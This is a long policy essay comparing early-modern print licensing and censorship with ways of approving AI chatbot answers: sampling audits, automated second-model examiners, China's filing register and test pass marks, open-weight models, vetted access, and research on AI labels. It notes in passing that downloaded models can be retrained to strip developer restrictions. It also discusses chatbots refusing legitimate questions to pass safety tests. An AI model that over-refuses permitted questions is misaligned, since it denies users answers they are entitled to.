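Examination before publication survived in science. Biagioli traces academic peer review, in which experts judge a paper before a journal accepts it, to the licensing powers that kings granted to academies. The Royal Society of London, chartered in 1662, and the French Academy of Sciences, under its statutes of 1699, could approve their own publications without an outside censor. In return, members had to review the manuscripts. The French academy printed the relevant articles of its statutes in its books, perhaps to explain this odd privilege to readers. Biagioli thinks the kings took little risk, because scientific papers seldom threatened anyone and members who depended on royal favour were unlikely to approve anything seditious.

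Some officials both censored print and promoted it. The mathematician Michelangelo Ricci, a high-ranking censor for the Holy Office, was the main promoter of the first Italian learned journal, which began publication in Rome in 1668.

Peer review descended only indirectly from censorship. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965*, date the term "peer review" only to the early 1970s. The Royal Society's journal began as the private business of the Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, and the Society took it over only in 1752. Still, the two practices are similar enough that comparing them helps explain why peer review lasted when state licensing did not. A referee examines a few texts in a field he knows, and the author may later referee someone else's work. A rejected author can go to another journal or, in physics, post the paper online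 without review. Even so, Biagioli cites studies showing that referees tend to penalize unconventional work and detect little fraud.

### Which causes would recur with AI

Some of the problems with licensing print arose because books were on paper. Customs officers had to store imported books, smugglers had to carry them over mountains, and inspectors needed a paper list. A rule about AI software would avoid these problems. England's limits on presses also relied on heavy machines that only a few workshops owned. Training the most advanced models requires even scarcer equipment, but anyone can copy an open-weight model once its developer has released it.

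Borders would matter at least as much to AI regulators as they did to French officials. A developer in a country without licensing could publish an open-weight model that people elsewhere could download in minutes. Regulators in a country with strict rules would then be tempted to do what Malesherbes did and quietly tolerate domestic products they would not endorse, to keep the business from going abroad.

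Examiners would probably run short again, this time because regulators need people who understand the systems and can keep up with changes to them, even if software can read the text quickly. Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed knowledge needed to write good rules for a fast-moving industry, so they turn to the companies they are regulating. The Stationers were useful to the English government for the same reason, and L'Estrange's complaints about them would apply to any AI company that helped to police its competitors. Such a company would have more reason to report a rival for copying its model than to report a danger they shared.

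Compulsory licensing is much more vulnerable than a voluntary seal to a loss of government support. Bishops still grant the imprimatur in countries whose governments ignore it, because Catholic authors and schools want it. A licence that AI companies obtained only because the law required it would have no such demand behind it if a new government lost interest in enforcement.

Vagueness is the easiest of these faults to avoid. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for medical chatbots, and the rule would mean the same thing after an election. A power to refuse "harmful" or "biased" answers would raise the objection the Commons made to "offensive" books, because the meaning of those words would depend on who held office. Legislators could also give any AI licensing law an expiry date, as Parliament did in 1662, so that its supporters would have to defend its record to keep it.

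## Whether AI is too unlike print for the comparison to hold

Google researchers Rida Qadri, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Remi Denton point out in *AI is (not) the new* that people who compare AI to the printing press seldom specify which property of the press they mean. The comparison might concern the number of copies, the threat to established authorities or the speed of cultural change, and each would suggest a different rule for AI.

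A technology's consequences can be divided into structural ones, which follow from how the machine works, and contingent ones, which depend on what people choose to do with it. The press's ability to produce thousands of identical texts was structural. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also depended on translators who put scripture into everyday languages and princes who protected reformers.

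Prior approval relied on each printed copy matching the manuscript, so an examiner's judgment of the manuscript held for every copy. Critics of the comparison are right that AI differs here, because a chatbot composes a new answer for each request, and approving one answer tells an authority little about the next.

Qadri and colleagues are more concerned with whether readers can trace sources. A library catalogue or search engine points readers to a source they can judge. A language model blends patterns from all its training text before it writes, so its answer has lost the link to any one source. A chatbot that looks up documents first restores only part of that link, because the reader still gets the model's rewording.

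Chatbots have also been compared with encyclopedias. Diderot's readers could see who had written an entry, what the editors had included and how they had framed it, and could dispute these choices. A chatbot's user cannot see which views the model left out. The Roman Index was more open because it publicly listed the books Rome objected to, and a censored copy of Copernicus showed the censor's ink. A company could train a view out of its model without leaving a visible gap. An authority that controlled AI answers could therefore hide its censorship better than the Congregation of the Index did.

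Qadri and colleagues concede that the line between what is structural and what is contingent is open to dispute. Models may be opaque partly because companies do not publish their training data or spend enough on studying how the models work. For high-stakes subjects, Qadri and colleagues suggest limiting chatbots to searching and summarizing fixed databases that people can audit. A medical college or a church could approve such a database much as it approves a book, though Magisterium AI's answer on women deacons shows that a chatbot with a library of documents can still misstate them.

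*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that the press amplified the power of people who already had it, whereas AI systems wield power themselves. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) rejects the idea that AI begins a new epoch and groups chatbots with search engines and social media. Dickinson writes that "Fraud is still fraud" and thinks the law has faced most of AI's problems before.

A comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholarship that draws lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and finds that scholars use the analogy for several purposes that do not rely on similarity. Much of the history of licensing is useful in the same way. The Stationers used their policing powers against business rivals because of their position, not because of anything particular to print. Where licensing did depend on the properties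 of print, each difference between print and AI has to be considered separately.

### Too many answers to read

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2.627 billion messages a day from people on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives 2.5 billion as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed.

The present number is probably much higher. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who put the figure at 1.2 billion in November 2026. If each of them sent as many messages as users did in 2025, the daily total would be about 4.5 billion. That may be low, since OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

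ChatGPT produces 2.5 billion answers a day. At one minute each, reading a day's answers would take about 5.2 million people working eight hours. English printers published 3,666 titles in all of 1642, and ChatGPT produces that many answers in about an eighth of a second.

An authority could read only sensitive answers. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. That is still 47.5 million messages a day, enough to occupy 99,000 examiners.

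The usual alternative is to read a sample. Suppose an examiner picks 3,000 answers at random from everything a chatbot wrote in a day and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 3,000 good answers in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An examiner who finds no bad answers in a random sample of about 3,000 from a chatbot can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one answer in a thousand is bad. At 2.5 billion answers a day, that limit still allows 2.5 million bad ones. To lower the limit to one in a million, the examiner would need three million faultless answers, and the chatbot could still give 2,500 bad ones a day.

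A random sample is also poor at finding rare dangers. If one question in 10,000 concerns a particular combination of drugs and the model gets 5 percent of these wrong, it would give 12,500 wrong answers a day on that subject alone. Yet a random sample of 3,000 questions would have about a three in four chance of including none about those drugs. An examiner worried about drug doses should draw all 3,000 questions from that subject, which gives a much better estimate of the risk there but no information about anything else.

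### What an authority can approve instead

Since nobody can read the answers in advance, approval has to apply to whatever produces them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making of AI output into eight stages, from the human works used to train a model to the adjustments its developers make after release. The paper is for copyright lawyers, but an examiner could also step in at these stages.

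| Stage | What an examiner could check | How long the finding would last |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A sample from each source | Until the developer adds data |
| Model | Answers to a set of test questions | Until the next update |
| Service built on the model | Its instructions, filters and reference library | Until the company changes any of them |
| Single answer | The whole text | Indefinitely, but for one user |

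Approving a model resembles approving a book in one respect, which is that every server running the same version has an identical copy of the model's file. But an examiner can read a whole book, whereas no one can learn what a model will say by reading its billions of parameters, so the examiner has to ask it questions and infer the rest.

Churches faced a similar problem with sermons. A preacher might give a new one every week, so bishops licensed the preacher rather than each sermon. In Elizabethan England, clergy without a licence to preach were supposed to read aloud from the Book of Homilies, a collection of official sermons. An AI company could similarly have its chatbot give stored, approved answers on the riskiest subjects, such as overdoses, and compose its own answers to everything else.

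A licensed preacher was one man whom his bishop could question and dismiss. A model has no reputation to lose, so a licence also has to bind the company that runs it. The company can keep records, report failures and pay damages. The examiner would still be approving answers the model has not yet produced, based on a test and the company's conduct.

### Answers for one person at a time

A printer's error remained in every copy, and Rome could not make owners correct their books. Gingerich found that hardly any owners outside Italy had made the changes Rome ordered to Copernicus's book. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the model or its instructions, and the change applies to every user's next question. This weakens the case for approval in advance, because correction after release works much better than it did with printed books.

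A bad book circulated among many readers, one of whom might notice the error and complain to a bishop or write a reply, but a bad AI answer may reach only the person it misleads. This strengthens the case for testing AI systems before release.

AI companies have a written record of what each person asked and what the chatbot replied, which no inquisitor had. Chatterji and colleagues showed that researchers can study such records without seeing any messages. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted about 1.1 million messages by subject and purpose.

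The study's sample left out conversations that users had deleted, people who were not logged in, and anyone who gave an age under 18. These protections are sensible for a study of general use, but a safety auditor who adopted them would miss children, the users regulators worry about most. Dropping them would make the audit more like opening private letters than inspecting a bookshop.

### A few companies answer most of the questions

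Two companies account for most use of chatbot apps. Fortune (2026) reports estimates from the data firm Apptopia that ChatGPT had 45.3 percent of the app market in early 2026 and Google's Gemini had 25.2 percent. A year earlier, ChatGPT had 69.1 percent and Gemini had 14.7 percent, so the market had become less dominated by one company.

Chatbots are also taking over some of the work of search engines. OpenAI says that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison. The figure calls for some caution, because TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put Google at about 14 billion searches a day in 2025. A fifth of that would be 2.8 billion, more than all the messages ChatGPT received a day in June 2025. Either ChatGPT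 use has grown a great deal since then or the two companies count searches differently.

This concentration makes authorization easier. The English Parliament had to limit London to twenty master printers by law and still failed to control them. An AI regulator would start with a handful of large companies that have lawyers and known addresses.

Concentration in the AI industry also makes mistakes and abuses more serious. A sixteenth-century author whom Paris banned might find a printer in Lyon. But a government that persuaded two companies to avoid a subject would affect most chatbot users at once, and a flawed but well-meant rule would affect just as many. Zhang's case against licensing depends on users having many competing sources, so he endorses rules to deter concentration. If those rules fail, that weakens both his argument for leaving answers to competition and the argument for giving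 one authority control over what the leading companies say.

### An examiner as fast as the writer

A second language model can read every answer before the user sees it, check it against written rules, and block it or pass it on. This removes the shortage of readers that troubled Roman censors from 1575 on, and it avoids Milton's objection that no learned man would spend his life reading other people's manuscripts.

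It leaves a problem with rare errors, which some invented but plausible figures make clear. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is bad, and that the automated examiner catches 95 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. On 2.5 billion answers a day, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 2.4 million | 125,000 |
| Good answers | 25 million | 2.47 billion |

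Only about 9 percent of the flagged answers would be bad. If the software blocked everything it flagged, it would withhold 25 million good answers a day to stop 2.4 million bad ones. That might be reasonable where a bad answer could kill someone, but not where it gets a date wrong. Reviewing the flagged answers at one minute each would take about 57,000 people, which is far fewer than 5.2 million but still an enormous staff.

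An automated examiner may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, just as competing chatbots may make the same mistakes as each other. For drug doses, a fixed list approved by pharmacists would be a better check than a second model.

Automated reading also changes what a censor can do. The old systems were often lax because censors lacked the time to enforce the rules, and readers benefited from that. An automated examiner would apply its rules to every sentence. This difference most strengthens both the practical case for authorization and the fear of it, because a lack of staff would no longer keep rules, including bad ones, from being enforced.

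### China's register of approved chatbots

China has gone furthest in requiring approval of chatbots, and it approves whole services rather than individual answers. Any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people has to file with the authorities. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, describe a "dual filing" requirement. The provider files its algorithm with the central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its generative service with the regulator's provincial office. A company that builds an app on another provider's filed model only has to register locally, as Digital Policy Alert explains.

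The latest totals, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October. September and October added 133 services, about two a day, including three that run on phones and one designed to interact like a person. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so the register grew by two-thirds in ten months.

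Each app must display the name of the filed model it uses and its filing number, either prominently or on its product page. A sixteenth-century reader would have found the examiner's approval in a similar place, at the front of the book, but the filing number does not identify the official who granted it.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It covers 31 types of risk and sets pass marks for providers, and regulators and outside testers can also use it. Tech Jack Solutions, a website with guidance on AI rules, gives the figures for refusals.

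| What the provider tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| A sample from each source of training data | No more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content |
| A sample of the model's answers | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused |
| 300 legitimate questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

A 90 percent pass mark does not mean that users would see 250 million bad answers out of 2.5 billion. Providers build their test banks from questions that can make a model produce risky output, and ordinary users mostly ask about other things. The standard also defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so a service's filters could stop some of the failures.

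Without a limit on refusals, a nervous company could pass a safety test by refusing everything, as Venetian publishers avoided whole subjects after 1559. The Chinese standard counts that as a failure and tells providers to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or clearly invite illegal or unhealthy content. A sample of 300 questions is too small to enforce the limit precisely, though. A model that wrongly refused exactly 5 percent of legitimate questions would pass a little more than half the time.

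The result also depends on which questions the testers consider legitimate. The Chinese rules that Zhang translates put separatism, damage to national unity and social stability, and false information in a single list of prohibited content. When journalists tried the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Refusing a question about Tiananmen would hurt a model's refusal score only if the question was in the bank of legitimate questions. Under the standard, providers should also bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", which is nearly the same test that Milton accused licensers of applying.

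DeepSeek, Baidu, and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. These companies know what a model can do, as the Stationers knew printing, but they also have an interest in rules that their own products can pass. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

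The Chinese system at least shows that a state can register more than a thousand AI services and test them against numerical pass marks without reading every answer. But the filing totals do not show how many applicants failed, what they changed to pass, or whether users got safer answers.

### Models that anyone can download

Chinese regulators can act against a service that skips its filing, but they have much less control over an open-weight model once its developer has published it. A French reader who wanted a forbidden book from Neuchâtel had to wait for it and pay the smuggler, whereas a downloaded model costs almost nothing to copy. Lee and colleagues explain that its new owner can also modify it, for example by training it further to remove the developer's restrictions.

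A licence that kept the public from using some ability of closed models would therefore work only until an open-weight model had the same ability, unless the rule also covered open-weight releases and other countries enforced it. A delay of a few months would still give software companies time to repair flaws that a new model could find, but it would do little for an authority that wanted people never to read an opinion.

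Most people will go on using approved services anyway, because large models are hard to run. Lee and colleagues call a model on its own "an inert artifact" that only technical experts with substantial computing resources can use. Someone has to deploy it as a service before the general public can use it, and a regulator can find that person more easily than it can find a file. Booksellers were in a similar position under the rules of 1564, which made them account for their stock wherever it came from. People with technical skill can therefore avoid licensing most easily, just as educated Italians who knew Latin could read books that shopkeepers could not. Models that run on an ordinary phone will make it easier for everyone else.

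Open-weight models can also carry one country's restrictions into another. The Chinese pass mark applies to what the model itself produces, so a developer has a reason to train the model to avoid forbidden content instead of relying on a filter. Smugglers carried forbidden books out of the censor's reach, but a Chinese model downloaded abroad probably keeps some effects of that training. A skilled user can try to train them out.

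### Access for vetted users

A regulator or developer can also restrict a model to people it trusts, as Rome did with books through reading licences. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its language model LLaMA, offering the parameters to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. Within about a week, someone had posted the parameters online for anyone to copy.

Rome ran the same risk when it let a named physician keep a forbidden book, since he might lend it to a friend. But he could lend his copy to only one person at a time, and the friend might be caught with it, whereas Meta's vetting failed completely after a single leak.

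A company can keep a model on its own servers and let approved people use it there. AI companies have done this for security researchers, giving them models or functions that are withheld from the public. This gives the company more control than any reading licence gave the Church. It can check a person's identity, limit what they ask the model to do, record every request and end their access immediately. The Congregation of the Index could order a professor to correct his copy of Fuchs, but it could not watch him read it.

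Under that control, someone who studies a company's model for dangerous faults would have to ask the company's permission and work under its supervision, and the company could withdraw access from researchers whose criticism it disliked. Rome's licences went mostly to powerful people and to professionals in good standing, and a company that vets its users may favour similar applicants. An independent researcher may be as competent as a hospital's security team but find it much harder to prove, without an employer to confirm who they are and why they need the model.

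## What readers take a seal, a ban or a label to mean

Seals and labels help readers only if readers interpret them correctly. If a medical college certified a chatbot's answers on drug doses and patients assumed the seal also covered its diagnoses, the seal could do more harm than good.

### The note beside the imprimatur

Publishers often print a note beside the *nihil obstat* and imprimatur. A typical note describes them as declarations that the book is "free of doctrinal or moral error", but adds that the people who granted them do not necessarily agree with its "contents, opinions or statements". A bishop can therefore permit a book whose argument he thinks is foolish, as long as he finds no error of faith or morals in it.

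No survey seems to have asked Catholic readers whether they understood this, but indirect evidence suggests that many took the permission for an endorsement. Publishers would have little reason to print the note if everyone knew what it explains. In everyday English, "imprimatur" has also come to mean approval by any official body or important person, the meaning the note rules out. People may also hear of the permission without seeing the note. When a bishop granted an imprimatur to an iPhone app about confession in 2011, a Catholic news agency announced it in a headline, from which readers could not learn what the bishop had checked.

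Some readers did not treat the permission as final. Three times in the 1980s, people complained to Rome about religion textbooks that a bishop had approved, and Rome agreed with them and ordered the bishop to withdraw his approval. Those readers knew enough doctrine to find the errors, but the pupils who used the books did not, and copies already in classrooms would still have carried the bishop's name.

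### Bans as advertisements

Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used Rome's lists of forbidden books as a guide to what the library should collect. He held the post from 1602 to 1620 and also wrote against the Catholic Church, according to Bodleian Libraries' *Copy by Thomas James of his alphabetical subject catalogue of theological books*. In 1627 he published a general alphabetical index of the books Rome had prohibited, *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis*, whose full title states that he made it for the library's use and especially for its curators. The index also covered editions that Rome had expurgated or meant to expurgate, which would help a Protestant scholar who wanted the uncut text.

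Other Protestants had seen the same use for the lists. Lardner, in *'… through these words comes opinions into the world'*, describes a pirated copy of the Antwerp Index of 1571, which Jean Mareschal printed in Heidelberg in 1586 for Protestant buyers. He left the place of printing off the title page so that people would think of Lyon, where he had once worked. Lardner also wonders how many forbidden books survive because Irish Protestant archbishops found them more attractive once Rome had listed them. One archbishop owned a banned work by Jean Bodin, but this does not prove that he bought it because it was banned.

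By the seventeenth century, censors broadly accepted that they could no longer keep most books from people with time and money, according to *The Index of Prohibited Books makes a fine reading list*, The Spectator's review of Robin Vose's history. Readers who distrusted Rome took a book's listing in the Index as a recommendation.

Economists have measured a similar effect in the United States, where school districts and public libraries have removed many books about race, gender and sexuality since 2021. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses lending records from 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022 to compare the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 other books borrowed about as often before the bans. In the six months after a title's first ban, its circulation rose 12 percent relative to the comparison books. It rose 11 percent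 even in states without bans.

The gain came from publicity. Books by lesser-known authors gained about 25 percent, while those by established authors hardly gained at all. Titles that many people saw mentioned on Twitter also gained far more than the rest. The other 443 banned titles in the records, which got much less attention, showed no detectable change. Most bans pass unnoticed, which probably explains why *Book bans as political action* (2024), a summary of research by Marcelo Goncalves and colleagues, reports that bans did not generally increase sales. *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*, an account of the same research from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, likewise reports little effect on state or national interest in the books.

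This is consistent with the fall in printing of banned authors after the Paris Index. An American school board can clear its own shelves, but it cannot stop a publisher from printing the book or a shop from selling it. A French printer who ignored the Paris list risked his stock and his business. The studies also measured different things, since Ananthakrishnan and colleagues counted loans and Becker and colleagues recorded whether printers issued an author's work at all. A ban can increase demand for a book and also make it harder to get, and which effect is larger depends on how far the authority's power reaches. James, working in Oxford, was beyond Rome's power, much as a reader in a state without bans is beyond the power of a Texas school board.

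Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the same reservation about their own result and do not extend the result to a possible federal ban. Their records total loans by state, so they could not see what happened in the places that removed the books. Children there who had no other library may well have read less. For AI, the result suggests that a regulator who publicly refused a chatbot could advertise it to anyone able to download the model from abroad.

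### Whether an "AI-generated" label lowers belief in true statements

A source label makes no claim about truth, but in most experiments readers have treated it as evidence against the content.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had done all the work, not that the headline was false. Readers could therefore be just as skeptical of a labeled headline that a reporter wrote and AI only shortened.

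*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result for images. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling the AI-generated images in political news posts made participants less willing to believe or share the posts, including those that made true claims.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, separated the origin of an image from the truth of the claim beside it. They showed 24 posts, six of each kind in the table below, to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether each claim was true. One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and for the last group the researchers deliberately got a third of the labelling wrong. The table compares the group that saw no labels with the other two combined.

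| Post | Correct judgments when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Rose, from 82.1 percent without a label to 84.9 percent with one |
| AI image, true claim | Fell |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fell |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear change |

People used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true. This helped them when the AI image accompanied a false claim and misled them when it accompanied a true one. Overall, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, where zero means guessing. Someone with no general leaning towards belief or doubt would accept 59 percent of true claims and 41 percent of false ones without labels, and 58 and 42 percent with them. The loss is tiny, but lawmakers who require labels to fight misinformation hope for an improvement.

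The researchers could not find enough real posts that paired a true claim with an AI image, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts.

Other experiments found weaker or unexpected effects. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labels on political images changed people's views about who had made the images but not about whether they were true. Lin and Zhang (2026) reported that, among 433 participants, disclosing AI use made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. If that held up elsewhere, a labelling law could make readers worse at telling true posts from false ones, but the result comes from one small study and conflicts with most of the others on false claims.

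A label may also leave an argument just as persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases. This is compatible with the results on headlines, because a reader can weigh an argument without trusting its author but has to take a reported fact on trust. Labels therefore probably won't do much to protect voters from machine-written campaigning.

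Readers also make their own guesses about origin, whatever the label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. People who believed the image was AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was genuine. Labels did little to correct mistaken guesses about an image's origin.

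### What readers assume about everything else

A mark on some items can change how people judge the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the *implied truth effect* in 2020, after an experiment in which they attached warnings to some false headlines but not others. Participants believed the headlines with warnings less and the others slightly more, apparently because they assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked ones and found nothing wrong. The rise in belief was about a third as large as the fall.

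In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether AI labels make unlabelled images seem more authentic. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with genuine photographs and half with AI images, and asked whether each pictured event had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic), a label lowered an image's score by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised the score of the unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

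These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must label before labelling does more good than harm. If it labels a share *c* of them, the average belief in fakes changes by

0.019 × (1 − c) − 0.091 × c

This is zero when *c* is about 17 percent. Below that, labelling would make people believe fakes slightly more than if the platform had labelled nothing. The estimate assumes that the rise is the same however rare the labels are, but it would probably be smaller on a platform with few labels. The estimate may also exaggerate the harm because, when Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled genuine photographs and unlabelled fakes separately, the rise was clear only for the genuine photographs, where it is welcome. For the fakes it was 0.011 and could have been chance.

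Some evidence suggests that partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. The experiments on political posts found this effect, while Sanderson and colleagues found only limited signs of it. The most worrying result comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose participants were more easily fooled by false claims next to ordinary photographs once labels were in use. Old photographs with false captions are a common form of misinformation, and AI labels don't apply to them.

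### Wording and coverage

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one real social media post with a misleading AI image. An "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. If beliefs followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who saw no label would have believed the claim more than the average person who saw "AI-Generated". If the label had no effect, the number would be 50. The strongest wording, in the second experiment, stated that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. It lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which raises the 56 to about 63. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

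All of these posts were misleading, so the strongest label was also accurate. On a true post it would be a false accusation, so somebody would have to check each claim before using it. A plain "AI-generated" label doesn't require checking the claims.

The German experiment found no difference between the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels. But the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the two groups received much the same information.

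More detail about how a publisher used AI might reduce the unfair penalty on accurate content. "An editor wrote this article and used AI to translate it" is longer than "AI-generated", but it would correct the assumption that a machine did everything. The publisher's reason for using AI also seems to matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it used them to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money, though they still trusted photographs more.

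Pawelczyk and colleagues advise platforms to label as much AI content as they can. The new EU and California laws will not achieve that on their own, since neither covers all AI text. The other remedy is to also label items that don't need a warning. Pennycook and colleagues found that adding a "Verified" tag to true headlines removed the implied truth effect, because readers no longer had to guess why a headline had no warning. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" tag in the same way, and the Authors Guild already offers novelists something similar.

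A "Verified" tag needs examiners, who are in short supply, so it would be most practical on a narrow subject. For example, a chatbot could show a pharmacists' seal only beside doses it copies from their approved list, with a note that they had checked nothing else in the answer. Readers might then trust the rest of the answer a little less, which would be reasonable because nobody had checked it.

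## Who decides which answers are approved

By 1559 a Catholic bookseller might have had to consult lists of forbidden books from the universities of Paris (1544) and Louvain (1546), the Portuguese Inquisition (1547), the Spanish Inquisition (1551) and the pope (1559). Venice had also drafted its own lists. Becker and colleagues write that Rome considered its Index binding on every Catholic, whether or not a government accepted it. Few governments agreed. Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium adopted the Index of 1564 by edict, but France and most of Germany did not. Spain adopted the ten rules in that Index but never treated any Roman list as binding.

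Robert Bellarmine, the theologian who in 1616 delivered the Church's warning to Galileo to abandon the theory of a moving earth, held that popes had no direct power over kings in worldly matters and could intervene only when souls were at stake. Rome and Paris both understood this view correctly and objected to it for opposite reasons. In 1590 Pope Sixtus V put Bellarmine's *Controversies* on a new Index because it gave popes too little power, but Sixtus died that August before the list took effect, and Rome dropped the ban. In 1610 Bellarmine defended the same view in another book, and the high court of Paris banned that book because it gave popes too much power.

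The treatment of Copernicus's book also varied by place. Rome's decree of 1616 had no force in Spain, and the Spanish inquisitors never put the book on their own list, which probably explains why Gingerich found no corrected copies there. The University of Salamanca's statutes of 1561 had named Copernicus among the authors its professor of astrology could teach.

The Catholic lists of banned books agreed on Luther, so it hardly mattered who compiled them. For books about kings or planets, the verdict depended largely on who examined them. The same is likely to be true of AI. Any competent body would reject an answer that recommended a fatal drug dose, but different bodies would disagree about answers on abortion or immigration.

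### Governments as buyers

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order limiting which language models US agencies may buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The only ideology he named was "diversity, equity, and inclusion", together with ideas he associated with it.

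The case for the order is that the government is a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public is responsible for the answers, so it has to judge the product somehow, and voters can remove the officials who judge badly. The order also does not apply to private sales. Trump wrote that federal officials should be reluctant to regulate models sold to private customers.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should comply with the principles. Vendors must supply their usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guides for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may also ask for the hidden instructions a model receives, the types of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests. To test for bias, an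 examiner might request the best argument for gun control and the best argument against it, then compare their length and tone and check whether the model refused either.

Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. But government testing has dangers too. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause in June 2026 that would have let officials test models with secret questions. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, officials would have had to reveal the tests only when they cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a vendor.

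The GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the GSA still has to complete a formal rulemaking.

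Other departments have written their own instructions. The Department of Energy issued *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) in May. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October, with a memo stating that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The GSA's changes partly relieved lawyers who had criticized the drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worries that officials could apply it to whatever they dislike (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The Commons had the same worry about the word "offensive" in 1695. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration with a political agenda could still try to coerce a vendor, though the shorter clause gives it less room to do so.

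The effects may also reach people who never deal with the government. A company that sells one model to everybody has some reason to train it to suit its largest customer. Outsiders would struggle to detect such training.

### Private verifiers

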